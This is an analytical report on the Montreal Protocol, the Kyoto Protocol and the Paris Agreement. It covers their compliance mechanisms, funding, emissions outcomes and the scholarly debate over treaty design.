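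Donors had paid more than $4 billion into the fund by the early 2020s. That is little compared with the cost of most climate policies, and it bought the participation of the countries whose use was growing fastest. It also gives developing countries a continuing claim to funding, so the parties argue over the amount every three years. For 2027–2029, the technology panel estimated that between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion would be needed, allAfrica reported during the November 2026 meeting in Kigali. The parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent funds, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The budget for the previous three years was $965 million.

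### When a party misses a limit

The parties adopted a provisional procedure for handling violations in 1990 and a final one in 1992. A case can begin when another party complains, the Secretariat notices a problem in a country's data, or a government reports its own failure. A committee of ten parties looks into the causes and recommends to the full meeting of the parties how to respond. Responses range from technical and financial help, through formal warnings, to suspending a party's rights under the protocol, including its right to trade the chemicals with other parties.

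Russia was the first serious test of the protocol's non-compliance procedure. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not end CFC production by 1996. Its economy had collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up, and its factories could not afford to convert. As an industrialised country, it was not eligible for help from the Multilateral Fund.

That December, the parties decided to support international aid for Russia, on condition that it supplied data and a plan, and to restrict its exports of the chemicals in the meantime. Russia objected to the export restrictions, but the meeting adopted the decision anyway. A group of donor governments and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, then paid for the closures. Russia stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late.

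The case went fairly well because Russia admitted the problem and wanted the money. During the delay, however, smugglers sold cheap CFCs in Western countries where legal supplies had run short. This black market was the main reason the parties made licences compulsory in 1997.

The procedure works less well when nobody reports the violation. Scientists at NOAA and elsewhere measure CFC-11 in the air at remote stations to work out how much the world emits. In May 2018 a team led by NOAA's Stephen Montzka reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, as *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* explains, but these leaks should fall as the stock shrinks. The rise therefore pointed to new, illegal production.

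That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam makers in China had told its investigators they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and because legal substitutes had become scarce. The HCFC cuts of 2007 had contributed to the shortage. In 2019 a second team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, to eastern China. Nobody has confidently located the rest, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough.

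*Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (Dhomse, Feng and colleagues, 2019) estimates from modelling that ten years of illegal CFC-11 production for foam would delay the disappearance of the ozone hole by a few years. If total CFC-11 emissions stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year, the delay would be well over a decade.

The emissions fell quickly. By 2019 they were about 18,000 tonnes below the 2018 level, roughly where they had been before the rise. China had inspected foam makers, seized illegal stocks and prosecuted some producers. The parties never formally found it in breach. They asked their panels for more analysis and pressed China in meetings, while the published measurements made the problem impossible to deny. The episode is good evidence for independent monitoring but much weaker evidence for the formal procedure, which relies mainly on governments'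 own data.

### Kigali and the limits on HFCs

HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, and some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 their use was growing 10 to 15 per cent a year, largely because the protocol had forced users to give up the older chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

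The parties needed a legal justification for adding a greenhouse gas to an ozone treaty. They found it in the Vienna Convention, which covers adverse effects that include changes in climate linked to the ozone layer. A general duty that required almost nothing in 1985 therefore helped to support a detailed one 31 years later. The practical argument was that substitutes existed for many uses, and that the protocol already had the reporting rules and the Fund needed to control a small number of manufactured chemicals.

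The amendment took seven years to negotiate and sets different timetables for different groups:

| Group | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialised countries | 2019 for most | 85 per cent by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80 per cent by 2045 |
| India, several Gulf states and some others | 2028 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

By 18 November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The 22 others include Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. If HFCs had already been on the protocol's lists, an adjustment would have bound all 22 within a year. They still have an incentive to join before 2033, when the amendment's parties must stop trading HFCs with countries outside it.

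World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets. These results are encouraging, but the early targets for developing countries are fairly easy because their baselines include an allowance for the HCFCs they are giving up. The larger benefits are still projections. The Ozone Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with a future in which HFC emissions almost triple by 2050.

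### What has happened to the ozone layer

The head of the Ozone Secretariat told the 2026 meeting that parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The figure can only refer to the uses that the protocol limits, since some exempt uses have grown. Levels in the atmosphere fall more slowly than production. In the Antarctic stratosphere, they have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

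The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of December, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Single years are a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole averaged 25 million square kilometres, and could have been up to 3.5 million larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

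### The gaps that remain

The most serious known gap is that the definition of production leaves out chemicals used up as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this output would escape and that feedstock use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual loss at 3.6 per cent. Feedstock use also rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Refindustry's article on the same research, *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*. Together, these figures imply emissions about nineteen times higher than the assumed leak rate would have produced if use had stayed constant since 2000.

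Reimann and colleagues calculate that continued leaks at this rate could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven. Susan Solomon, a co-author who helped explain the ozone hole in the 1980s, called feedstocks "a bug in the system" in an MIT article.

The protocol also does not control emissions from old equipment, because its limits apply to making and buying the chemicals rather than releasing them. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* estimates that leaks from old refrigerators, air conditioners and foam could delay the recovery of the ozone hole by up to six years. The Fund now helps 127 developing countries inventory these stocks and plan for their disposal.

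Measurements also show more HFC-23 than governments' reports account for. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in chemical plants. At the 2026 meeting the parties encouraged one another to share data on it voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for further work. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them, or on measures to improve licensing and combat illegal trade.

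Feedstocks may be harder to deal with than the chemicals the parties have already phased out. The parties can lower a production limit through an adjustment, but they cannot easily use one to change what counts as production. Ending the exemption would probably take an amendment, and a country with a large feedstock industry could decline to ratify it.

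## Climate: Kyoto's binding national targets

When governments began negotiating a climate treaty in 1991, they followed the order that had just worked for ozone, agreeing on general duties first and limits later. They adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on national emissions, in December 1997. All 36 countries that remained bound by their targets through the protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012, complied with them. But world emissions in those years were 41 per cent above their 1990 level, as Trio reports in *The Kyoto Protocol was not a failure* (2024), a briefing for a Swedish environmental group.

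### What the 1992 convention required

The convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Every party must publish an inventory of its emissions and have a programme for dealing with climate change. The industrialised countries, including those of the former Soviet bloc, are listed in Annex I and must also adopt policies to limit their emissions and report on the results.

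The only number in these duties is an aim, split between two paragraphs. The first recognises that returning emissions to earlier levels "by the end of the present decade" would help. The second has countries report on their policies "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". The two paragraphs do not oblige any country to return to its 1990 level by 2000. The European Community had wanted a firm target, but the United States had refused one. In 1998 Barrett listed projections for 2000 that put American emissions 4 per cent above their 1990 level and the EU's 3 per cent above, neither of which would have breached the treaty.

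Unlike the ozone convention, the climate convention required its first conference of the parties to review whether these duties were adequate.

### The Berlin Mandate and the Senate's reply

The convention's first conference met in Berlin in the spring of 1995 and decided that the existing commitments were not adequate. Its decision, the Berlin Mandate, opened talks on a protocol or similar instrument with numerical limits for Annex I countries, for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. Governments were to finish by the third conference, in 1997. The climate convention thus had a more direct part in producing its protocol than the ozone convention did, since the Vienna Convention's conference had not yet met when states adopted the Montreal Protocol.

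The Mandate also ruled out new commitments for developing countries, because they had caused much less of the past warming and, under the convention, richer countries should take the lead. The Montreal Protocol had handled a similar complaint by giving developing countries limits with a ten-year delay, but the Berlin Mandate set no limits for them and no date for discussing any.

On 25 July 1997, before the talks were over, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*) for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. *S. Res. 98* (U.S. Senate, 1997) opposed signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would set new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. These commitments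 did not have to be equal cuts, and a slower rise in emissions might have been enough, but any protocol that followed the Berlin Mandate would not meet this condition.

The resolution was not law, but ratifying a treaty requires the support of two thirds of the Senate, so the vote was a reliable sign that the protocol would fail there. American negotiators still accepted a 7 per cent cut in Kyoto five months later. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

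### Allowances, trading and credits

Kyoto's Annex B set each industrialised country a limit for six greenhouse gases, as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Targets for the first commitment period* lists cuts of 8 per cent for the fifteen countries then in the EU, 7 for the United States and 6 for Japan and Canada. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their base-year levels, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8 per cent and Iceland by 10. Together, the targets would cut emissions by about 5 per cent.

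Each country's limit applied to its total emissions over the five years 2008 to 2012, so a single cold winter or a recession would not decide whether it complied. The country received its limit as units, each allowing one tonne of carbon dioxide or the amount of another gas with the same warming effect. After 2012, it had to hand in one unit for every tonne it had emitted in those five years.

To meet their targets, countries could buy allowances from one another, which moved emissions around without changing the overall cap. They could also earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions elsewhere. If the host country also had a target, it converted some of its own allowances into the credits, so the cap again stayed the same. Projects in developing countries came under the Clean Development Mechanism, and its credits were additional to the cap. If a wind farm in India would have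 been built anyway, each credit from it let a buyer emit an extra tonne without a matching reduction elsewhere.

Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that about 55 per cent of the credits issued under this mechanism came from destroying two industrial gases, HFC-23 and nitrous oxide, which was cheap and very profitable. They also show that a surplus of allowances weakened the checks on projects in countries with targets. Ukraine, which had far more allowances than it needed, credited projects at nitric acid plants against the most lenient baseline it could, while France, which had few to spare, was much stricter with the same kind of project.

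### Entry into force and the penalty

To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by 55 parties to the convention, including industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, according to UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The United States had 36 per cent by Barrett's table. Once it refused to ratify, the other industrialised countries had 64 per cent, and Russia, with about 17 per cent, could block the protocol alone. Russia ratified in 2004, arguably in exchange for the EU's support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization, as Morel and Shishlov put it. The protocol entered into force in February 2005.

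Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Its threshold for entry into force protected early ratifiers from having to act alone, but it gave the remaining countries no reason to follow and gave Russia a good deal of bargaining power.

A compliance committee handled countries that broke the rules. A country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for every excess tonne. It would also have to submit a plan for catching up, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. Suspension from trading was a real threat to countries with allowances to sell. The committee suspended Ukraine in 2011 for a faulty emissions inventory and lifted the suspension in 2012.

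The 30 per cent surcharge was much weaker. It would be deducted from a future target that the country had not yet agreed to, and the country could demand a more generous target in response. It could also leave the protocol with a year's notice. The surcharge's legal basis was doubtful too, because the protocol allowed binding penalties only by amendment and the parties adopted this one by an ordinary decision.

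### How Japan complied

Japan's case shows how the parts worked together. Its base-year emissions were 1,261.3 million tonnes, according to UNFCCC figures. Its target was 94 per cent of that, or 1,185.7 million tonnes a year, which gives an allowance of 5,928.3 million over five years. Japan handed in 6,392.4 million units to cover its emissions, according to the Government of Japan's *Report upon expiration of the additional period for fulfilling commitments by Japan* (2015). The table shows where those units came from.

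| Source of units | Million tonnes, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|
| Japan's own allowance | 5,928.3 |
| Carbon absorbed by forests and urban planting in Japan | 243.6 |
| Credits from projects abroad | 164.5 |
| Allowances bought from other countries | 56.0 |
| **Total handed in** | **6,392.4** |

Without the last three sources, Japan would have been 464 million tonnes over its limit, or nearly 8 per cent. It had bought more allowances than it needed and asked to carry 171 million over to the next period. Many of the allowances it bought came from the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia, which promised to spend the proceeds on cutting emissions at home.

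Japan's emissions averaged 1.4 per cent more than in the base year. Japan's Ministry of the Environment reported in *Japan's National Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Fiscal Year 2012* that the official result, after counting forests and all the credits Japan had acquired, was a cut of 8.4 per cent. Both figures are correct under the rules. The shutdown of nuclear plants after the 2011 earthquake made Japan's task harder, and buying units abroad was a legitimate response. But a reader who saw only the compliance record would not know that Japan's emissions had risen.

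### Who complied, and why it was easy

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final data for the 36 countries that took part throughout. Nine emitted more than their targets and needed units from elsewhere. With those units counted, all 36 complied. As a group, they were below their joint limit by 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

Most of this margin came from the collapse of the Soviet bloc's economies after 1990 and had little to do with the protocol. Emissions there fell steeply, but the targets still used the old base years. The surplus allowances, known as "hot air", came to 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Morel and Shishlov calculate that if the targets had accounted for the falls up to 1997, the group's joint target would have been a cut of 22.5 per cent instead of 4.

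Negotiators knew about the hot air in 1997 and expected the United States to buy much of it. The surplus remained after the United States left. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's panel on climate science, predicted that the remaining countries would probably meet their joint target "with virtually no effort". Shishlov and colleagues find that even with the United States and Canada included, the group would have complied with about 1.4 billion tonnes a year to spare, partly because of the recession of 2008 and 2009.

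Canada was the only country to ratify a target and then abandon it. It gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the commitment period ended. It was 728 million units short, so the penalty would have cut its next allowance by some 946 million tonnes. The government said that staying in would have cost $14 billion. Morel and Shishlov estimate that this figure assumed a price of about $20 a tonne, whereas credits had fallen to around 10 cents by 2014, which would have reduced the cost to $70–80 million. Canadian buying would have raised the price somewhat, and nobody could be sure in 2011 that it would fall so far. Still, Canada could probably have complied by buying credits for a small sum, and the protocol had no way to penalize a country for leaving.

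### Did the targets reduce emissions?

To measure Kyoto's depth, researchers have to estimate emissions in a world without the protocol, and they have come to different answers.

In a 2012 study, the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared 40 countries between 1995 and 2007. Governments that accept climate targets might have cut emissions anyway, so a plain comparison could exaggerate the targets' effect. To address this, the economists used membership of the International Criminal Court, which reflects a government's general willingness to join treaties but should not directly affect its emissions. They found that Kyoto targets lowered emissions within a country's borders by about 7 per cent. The country's carbon footprint, which also counts emissions from making the goods it imports, did not change, and the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage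 points. This suggests that countries replaced some of their own emissions with emissions abroad.

Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) used a different method, synthetic control. For each large emitter with a target, they built a comparison country from a weighted mix of countries without one, chosen so that its emissions followed the same path as the real country's before the protocol. The estimated effect is the amount by which the real country's emissions later fell below the comparison's. They found little evidence that the targets reduced emissions.

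Nada Maamoun (2019) used a later version of the same method, which estimates the effect across all the countries with targets together. She found that their emissions were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without Kyoto. Statistical power may explain part of the disagreement, since an effect of that size is harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in one economy than in an average of many. Her estimate covers emissions inside national borders, so it doesn't rule out the shift abroad that Aichele and Felbermayr describe.

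How much manufacturing moved abroad is also uncertain. According to Morel and Shishlov, carbon dioxide emissions from what Kyoto countries outside the former Soviet bloc consumed rose by 5.9 per cent between 1990 and 2011. Yet the value of industrial output in the same countries was slightly higher in 2010 than in 1990, while industry's direct emissions were about a fifth lower. Some of that fall came from cleaner production, and some may have come from a shift away from steel and cement to goods that take less energy to make.

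Even the higher estimate implies only a small cut in world emissions. The 36 countries produced 24 per cent of global emissions in 2010, though the European Commission puts the protocol's coverage at about 18 per cent. If they would otherwise have emitted 7 per cent more, Kyoto lowered world emissions by under 2 per cent, and by less if some production moved elsewhere. Over the same two decades, emissions from developing countries doubled. From the start, world emissions could rise even with full compliance, because the protocol set no limit for the countries where most of the growth was happening and the United States had rejected its own limit.

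### Sunstein's comparison with Montreal

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that the United States led on the Montreal Protocol on ozone and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate, and that it based both decisions on its own costs and benefits. He presented estimates that were available to American policymakers, from the Environmental Protection Agency for Montreal and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

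| Estimated effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| The same ozone cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same climate cuts by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The second and third rows matter most for the comparison. By these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if every other country had refused to, so it did not need to worry about free riders. It would have lost money under Kyoto even if every party had complied.

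The main objection is that the $12 billion estimate of Kyoto's benefit is far too low. The estimate depends on how heavily an economist discounts damage to later generations and how much weight a model gives to catastrophes, and other economists make quite different choices. It also includes only Kyoto's own small effect on temperature, although supporters saw the protocol as a first step towards deeper and wider cuts. The ozone estimate, by contrast, included skin cancer deaths avoided as far ahead as 2165.

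This objection is a good reason not to conclude that climate action in general is not worth its cost, but it does less to weaken Sunstein's explanation of American behaviour. The benefits to the United States would have to be 27 times larger just to equal the estimated costs, and senators who feared for jobs were not using a lower discount rate. The cost estimate may also be too high, because buying hot air would have let the United States comply more cheaply than cutting emissions at home. But those purchases would have brought hardly any climate benefit.

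### The Doha Amendment

Kyoto's targets covered only 2008 to 2012, so the parties needed an amendment to continue them. They adopted one in Doha in December 2012, less than a month before the first period ended. It set new targets for 2013 to 2020, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand took none. The countries that took part produced only 11 per cent of world emissions, and the EU accounted for more than 85 per cent of that, according to Trio.

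The amendment could enter into force only after three quarters of the protocol's 192 parties, or 144, had accepted it. More than a hundred of those acceptances had to come from countries with no target of their own and little reason to hurry. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

The countries concerned had meanwhile kept their average emissions to about 74 per cent of the base-year level, well below their joint limit of 81 per cent. Trio contrasts their record with the weaker one of the industrialised countries that stayed out, but the countries that volunteered for targets were those already planning to cut emissions. The EU had written a 20 per cent cut by 2020 into its own law in 2009, and that law bound its members during the eight years before the amendment took effect. By then, governments had already moved on to the self-set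 pledges of the 2015 Paris Agreement, and no third round of Kyoto targets followed.

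## Climate: the Paris Agreement's national pledges and five-year reviews

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 is a binding treaty that requires each party to publish a climate plan of its own design, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), renew it every five years and report on its progress. It does not require any party to reach the target in its plan. Governments gave up binding emissions limits like those in the Kyoto Protocol, and in exchange they got an agreement that nearly every country joined, including China, India and, for a time, the United States.

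### How Copenhagen replaced negotiated targets

Governments had hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in December 2009. The United States still would not accept binding limits unless China and other large developing countries did, and those countries refused. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short text, the Copenhagen Accord. It invited industrialised countries to submit an emissions target for 2020 and developing countries to list the actions they would take, without any negotiation over the figures.

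The leaders could do this because they had already announced their numbers at home. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17 per cent from 2005 levels, the figure in a bill that the House of Representatives had passed but the Senate never passed. China promised to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent, which allowed its total emissions to keep rising.

Several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Tuvalu, objected to the Accord, so the conference took note of it instead of adopting it. A year later in Cancún, the parties brought the pledges into the UN process by an ordinary decision, over Bolivia's objection. By then, countries with about 80 per cent of world emissions had made pledges, far more than Kyoto's targets covered, so few governments wanted to return to Kyoto's approach. In 2013 the parties agreed to prepare national contributions before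 the Paris conference, and more than 180 countries had submitted one by the time the conference ended.

### Which duties bind

The Paris Agreement's drafters chose their verbs carefully, using "shall" for legal duties and "should" for recommendations. They used "will" for the rule that each plan goes further than the last, and that verb is harder to classify.

| Article | What it covers | Legal weight |
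|---|---|---|
| 4 | Prepare, publish and maintain a plan, and submit a new one every five years | Binding |
| 4 | Pursue domestic measures that aim to achieve the plan | Binding as a duty of effort |
| 4 | Make each plan go beyond the last and reflect the "highest possible ambition" | Expected; lawyers disagreed about whether it was a duty |
| 4 | Reach the target | Not binding |
| 13 | Report emissions and progress, and undergo expert review | Binding, with leeway for the poorest countries and small islands |
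| 14 | Take stock of collective progress every five years | Binding on the parties together |
| 15 | Answer to a committee on implementation and compliance | The committee cannot punish |

A country that promises a 40 per cent cut in emissions, makes a serious effort, reports honestly and achieves 30 per cent has not broken the Paris Agreement. A country that never files its report has broken it, even if it promised a 5 per cent cut and achieved 20.

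American law shaped this division. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers found that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, and the conference changed the word to "should" as a technical correction. A binding target would probably have needed approval from the Senate, which had objected to such targets in 1997. President Obama instead accepted the agreement on his own authority in September 2016. This allowed the United States to join quickly, but a later president could leave just as easily.

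### One turn of the ratchet

Supporters call the review cycle a ratchet because each new plan should go further than the last. In the first full cycle, countries submitted plans in 2020 or soon after, reviewed their progress together in Dubai in 2023, and were due to submit new plans in early 2025. The table also shows what happens to a state that does nothing.

| Step | Timing | If a state does nothing |
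|---|---|---|
| Plan | Every five years | The committee contacts it, offers help and can publish a finding that the plan is missing |
| Progress report | Every two years, first due at the end of 2024 | The same |
| Expert review and questions from other parties | After each report | Without a report there is nothing to review; skipping the questions can bring in the committee |
| Global stocktake | Every five years, first in 2023 | Nothing, since the stocktake does not assess individual countries |
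| New plan | 9 to 12 months before that year's conference, under the rule in UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers NDC synthesis report update* | The committee contacts it again, and the old plan remains on record |

The committee may not judge whether a target is high enough, and it cannot impose trade measures or fines. The pressure has to come from other governments, voters and campaigners who read the reports. They had little to read in the first cycle because the first progress reports were not due until a year after the stocktake. By November 2026 the parties had submitted 140 of them, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision for that month's COP31 conference in Turkey. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026.

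The same draft urged countries without a new plan to submit one "as soon as possible". The conference did not adopt even this request, because it could not reach consensus on the decision as a whole, UN climate chief Simon Stiell (2026) reported in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*.

### How the third round of plans went

The third round of plans was due in February 2025, but only 18 countries had submitted one by the end of that month, according to the UN Development Programme's monthly count (UNDP, 2025). The UN climate secretariat informally moved the deadline to September. *NDCs*, an analysis by the climate think tank E3G, argues that the delay weakened peer pressure on the largest emitters. A common deadline lets governments compare plans while there is still time to ask for better ones, and the EU could hardly press others when its own plan was late.

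Governments had submitted 64 new plans by the end of September 2025, according to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), and 113 by 9 November, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). By 18 November 2026, 167 of roughly 194 parties had submitted one. So most governments eventually carried out the central binding duty, but many were a year or more late.

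Some of the plans were also better designed. Of the first 64 countries to submit plans, 89 per cent set a target for the whole economy, up from 81 per cent in their previous plans. But the targets fell far short of what the 1.5°C goal requires. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest Emissions Gap Report, puts the expected cut in emissions by 2035 at 11 to 15 per cent from 2025 levels if countries carry out their plans in full. The scenario that returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot requires a 45 per cent cut.

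The UN climate secretariat's own synthesis puts the cut from 2019 levels at 6 per cent, or 9 per cent if countries also meet targets that depend on foreign help or other conditions. It covers 154 countries with 71 per cent of world emissions, according to AFP's *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (Muser Press, 2026). The estimate fell from 10 per cent a year earlier, partly because the secretariat removed the United States and partly because actual plans replaced its guesses about countries that had not yet filed.

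### Projected warming in 2015 and now

Warming projections have fallen less since Paris than UN officials often suggest. They say that the world was heading for more than 4°C before Paris and is now heading for about 2.6°C, but the first figure describes a world with little climate policy and the second assumes that every country keeps its promises. The table compares like with like as far as possible. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that scores national policies and targets, uses different methods from UNEP, so figures are more comparable within a row than between rows.

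| Projected warming by 2100 | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, national targets | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |
| UNEP, full implementation of pledges | 3 to 3.5°C | 2.6°C |

The 2026 figures are from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) and Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The latter also gives UNEP's current estimate of 2.8°C of warming under existing policies.

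The Tracker's projection of warming under actual policies has fallen by 0.9°C since 2015, almost to the level implied by the targets countries had set that year. Its projection under national targets has fallen by only 0.1°C. Changes in method account for some of this, and the 2015 projection for targets depended on optimistic assumptions about what countries would do after 2030. But the Tracker also finds that collective action has stalled for five years, the length of a full cycle of pledges and reviews.

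Cheaper technology probably explains more of the improvement than the pledges do. UNEP's executive summary, in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), reports that national policies have had real effects on emissions and that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. These causes are hard to separate because the cheap technology was partly a result of policy. German subsidies and Chinese factories had pushed down the price of solar panels well before the Paris Agreement.

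UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its projection of warming by 0.3°C. About 0.1°C of that came from a change in method, and the US withdrawal from the agreement was expected to cancel another 0.1°C. By this rough estimate, the new plans and policies lowered the projection by only about 0.1°C.

Emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Their growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

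### The argument over pledges

The political scientist Thomas Hale made the best-known theoretical case for the Paris design in a 2020 article on "catalytic cooperation". Hale points out that many emissions cuts also benefit the country that makes them, whereas the usual account of climate politics treats every cut as a sacrifice that benefits everyone else. He adds that countries differ in how much they want to act, and that early movers make it cheaper for others to follow. A treaty can therefore start with the willing countries and let costs and politics shift, without threatening punishment.

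Suppose a clean technology costs a country 3 to adopt at first, and each adoption lowers the cost for the next country by 0.5. Countries place different values on the cleaner air or new industries it brings.

| Country | Benefit to itself | Cost when its turn comes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| B | 2.7 | 2.5 | +0.2 |
| C | 2.2 | 2.0 | +0.2 |
| D | 1.7 | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| E | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

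Only A would adopt the technology at the original price, yet all five eventually adopt it. But if C's benefit is 1.9 instead of 2.2, C doesn't adopt, the price remains at 2.0, and D and E don't adopt either. A small subsidy to C would restart the process. A pledge from C would help only if it changed C's behaviour or persuaded manufacturers to invest.

The other main argument for Paris is that nearly every country has joined, whereas Kyoto's limits did not cover most of the world's emissions. Under Paris, China and India report on their policies through the same system as Europe, and a government that wants to do more can do so without waiting for a reluctant one to agree.

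Scott Barrett, whose work on trade restrictions helps to explain Montreal's success, thinks that pledges leave the incentive to free-ride intact. He and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge and review in a 2016 laboratory experiment, in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared loss. When players knew that others would review their contributions, they announced higher targets and pledges, but their contributions hardly changed. The experiment may understate the effect of review on governments, since students playing for small sums have no ministries or voters to answer to, but it is still a reason not to judge Paris by what countries announce.

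The political scientist David Victor and colleagues warned in 2017 that no major industrialised country was on track to meet its Paris pledge. Some countries are now on track, but the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that they typically chose targets much weaker than their current trends would deliver. Climate Action Tracker corrects for this by using a country's projected emissions wherever its target would allow more.

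Pledges that are met early are hard to interpret. In 2022, for example, India pledged that half its power capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030, and it reached that share in 2025. It may have picked an easy target, or solar power may have become cheaper faster than expected. Either way, by 2025 the pledge no longer required India to do more, though the deadline was still five years away.

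In a 2022 book with Charles Sabel, Victor treats Paris as a useful overall framework but expects most progress to come from smaller groups that solve problems industry by industry, much as Montreal's technology panels did. The record so far supports this view better than the hope that the five-year cycle will produce that progress by itself. Clean power has spread quickly because it became cheap. Steel, cement and aviation have no equally cheap clean alternatives yet, and most countries have little reason to go first.

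### What the International Court of Justice added

In 2023 the UN General Assembly, led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, asked the International Court of Justice what duties states have on climate change. Several large emitters told the Court that each country alone decides what goes into its climate plan. The judges unanimously rejected that position in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025.

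The Court held that a party has only limited discretion over its NDC. It must set its target with stringent due diligence, meaning the care it could reasonably take given its means and past emissions. Each plan must be more demanding than the last, which many lawyers had read as an expectation rather than a duty. Together, the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A party must also adopt measures reasonably capable of achieving its target, though missing the target is not automatically a breach.

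The 1.5°C standard hardened in small steps. The treaty's aim is to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The Court found that the parties had since made 1.5°C their primary goal through conference decisions in 2021 and 2023. Governments that accepted those decisions as political statements had thereby helped change the meaning of a treaty they had already ratified.

The opinion has limited practical force because it is not binding and sets no numerical target for any country. The plans submitted since then clearly fail the collective test, but that does not establish which country's plan is at fault. The Court can issue a binding judgment against a state only if that state accepts its jurisdiction, and the United States, China and Russia have no general declaration accepting it in force today. About 140 of the 167 new plans were submitted after the opinion, and they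 did not improve the Tracker's projection. Most governments had probably settled their targets by then, so the plans due in 2030 will be a better test of the opinion's effect.

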